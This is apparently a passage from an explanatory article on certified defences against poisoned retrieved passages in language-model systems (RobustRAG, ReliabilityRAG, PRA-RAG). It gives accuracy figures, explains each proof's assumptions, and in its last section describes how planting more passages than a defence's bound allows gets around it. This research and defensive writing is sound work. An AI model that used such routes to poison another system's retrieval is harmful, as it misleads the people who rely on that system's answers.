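| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified, one planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
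| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Under a PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage, RobustRAG answered 64 per cent of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 9 per cent for the undefended system. Accuracy against the best possible attack therefore lies between 34 and 64 per cent. Certified accuracy fell as the number of planted passages rose, and reached zero at five out of ten. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as the undefended system. The increase was less than tenfold because each call reads only one passage.

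Answering from each passage alone is poorly suited to questions that require combining several passages. If one passage names a bridge's architect and another says where the architect was born, neither passage alone is enough to answer "Where was the bridge's architect born?" Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, so it is unknown how much worse the method does on questions that need several. They suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones.

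RobustRAG can also give the model small groups of passages. In one test, using groups of three removed a 7-point loss of ordinary accuracy. But ten passages then make only four groups, so a single planted passage can corrupt a quarter of the votes.

### Later versions of the vote

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities loses too much information. Their system also gets a separate answer from each passage, but then uses another model to detect which answers contradict each other. It finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and gives the whole set to the language model at once. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages, since attackers usually find it harder to get a passage to the top of search results.

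With a perfect contradiction detector, this defence removes every planted passage as long as fewer than half are planted. With an imperfect one, the theorem requires that at most a fifth are planted, and the probability of success approaches 1 only as the number of passages grows. The theorem also limits how often the detector can wrongly report a contradiction between honest answers. For ten passages, two of them planted, the limit is less than 6.25 per cent of the time. Shen and colleagues' detector was about 91 per cent accurate on a standard test and 70 per cent accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests also count other kinds of error, so they don't establish whether the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

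*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids calling the language model for each passage. The method forms every combination of, say, two retrieved passages and represents each combination as a vector. It then finds the combination at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. The proof holds only if most combinations contain no planted passages. Ten passages make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean when two passages are planted. With three planted, only 21 pairs are clean and the guarantee fails.

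When a fifth of the retrieved passages were planted, PRA-RAG answered 71 per cent of MS MARCO questions correctly and the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time. The proof limits how far the combined vector can move, but it does not guarantee that the language model will give the same answer after a small move.

### Attacks outside the guarantee

An L2 radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. This is small compared with the budgets used to test adversarial training. A 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so an L∞ change of 4/255 can have an L2 size of √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1. If an attacker changes every value equally, a certificate at radius 1 covers less than one brightness step per value. Certified accuracy of 64 per cent at that radius is therefore not comparable with a similar robust accuracy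 at 4/255. A bright sticker or a rotated object usually falls outside both limits.

A certificate shows that a label is stable within a certain radius of the input, not that the label is correct. An attacker who changes an image by much more than that radius may reach one that the classifier confidently mislabels, and the new image can receive a valid certificate for the wrong label.

When a model reads retrieved passages, an attacker can get around the proof by planting more passages than it allows. In the original PoisonedRAG tests, almost all the passages the model read were planted, so a vote would not have helped. Filters may remove some planted passages before the vote, and retrieving more passages helps if the extra ones are not planted. An operator could also allow only one vote per website, but this would not stop someone who controls many sites. The Pravda network, for example,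 has about 150.
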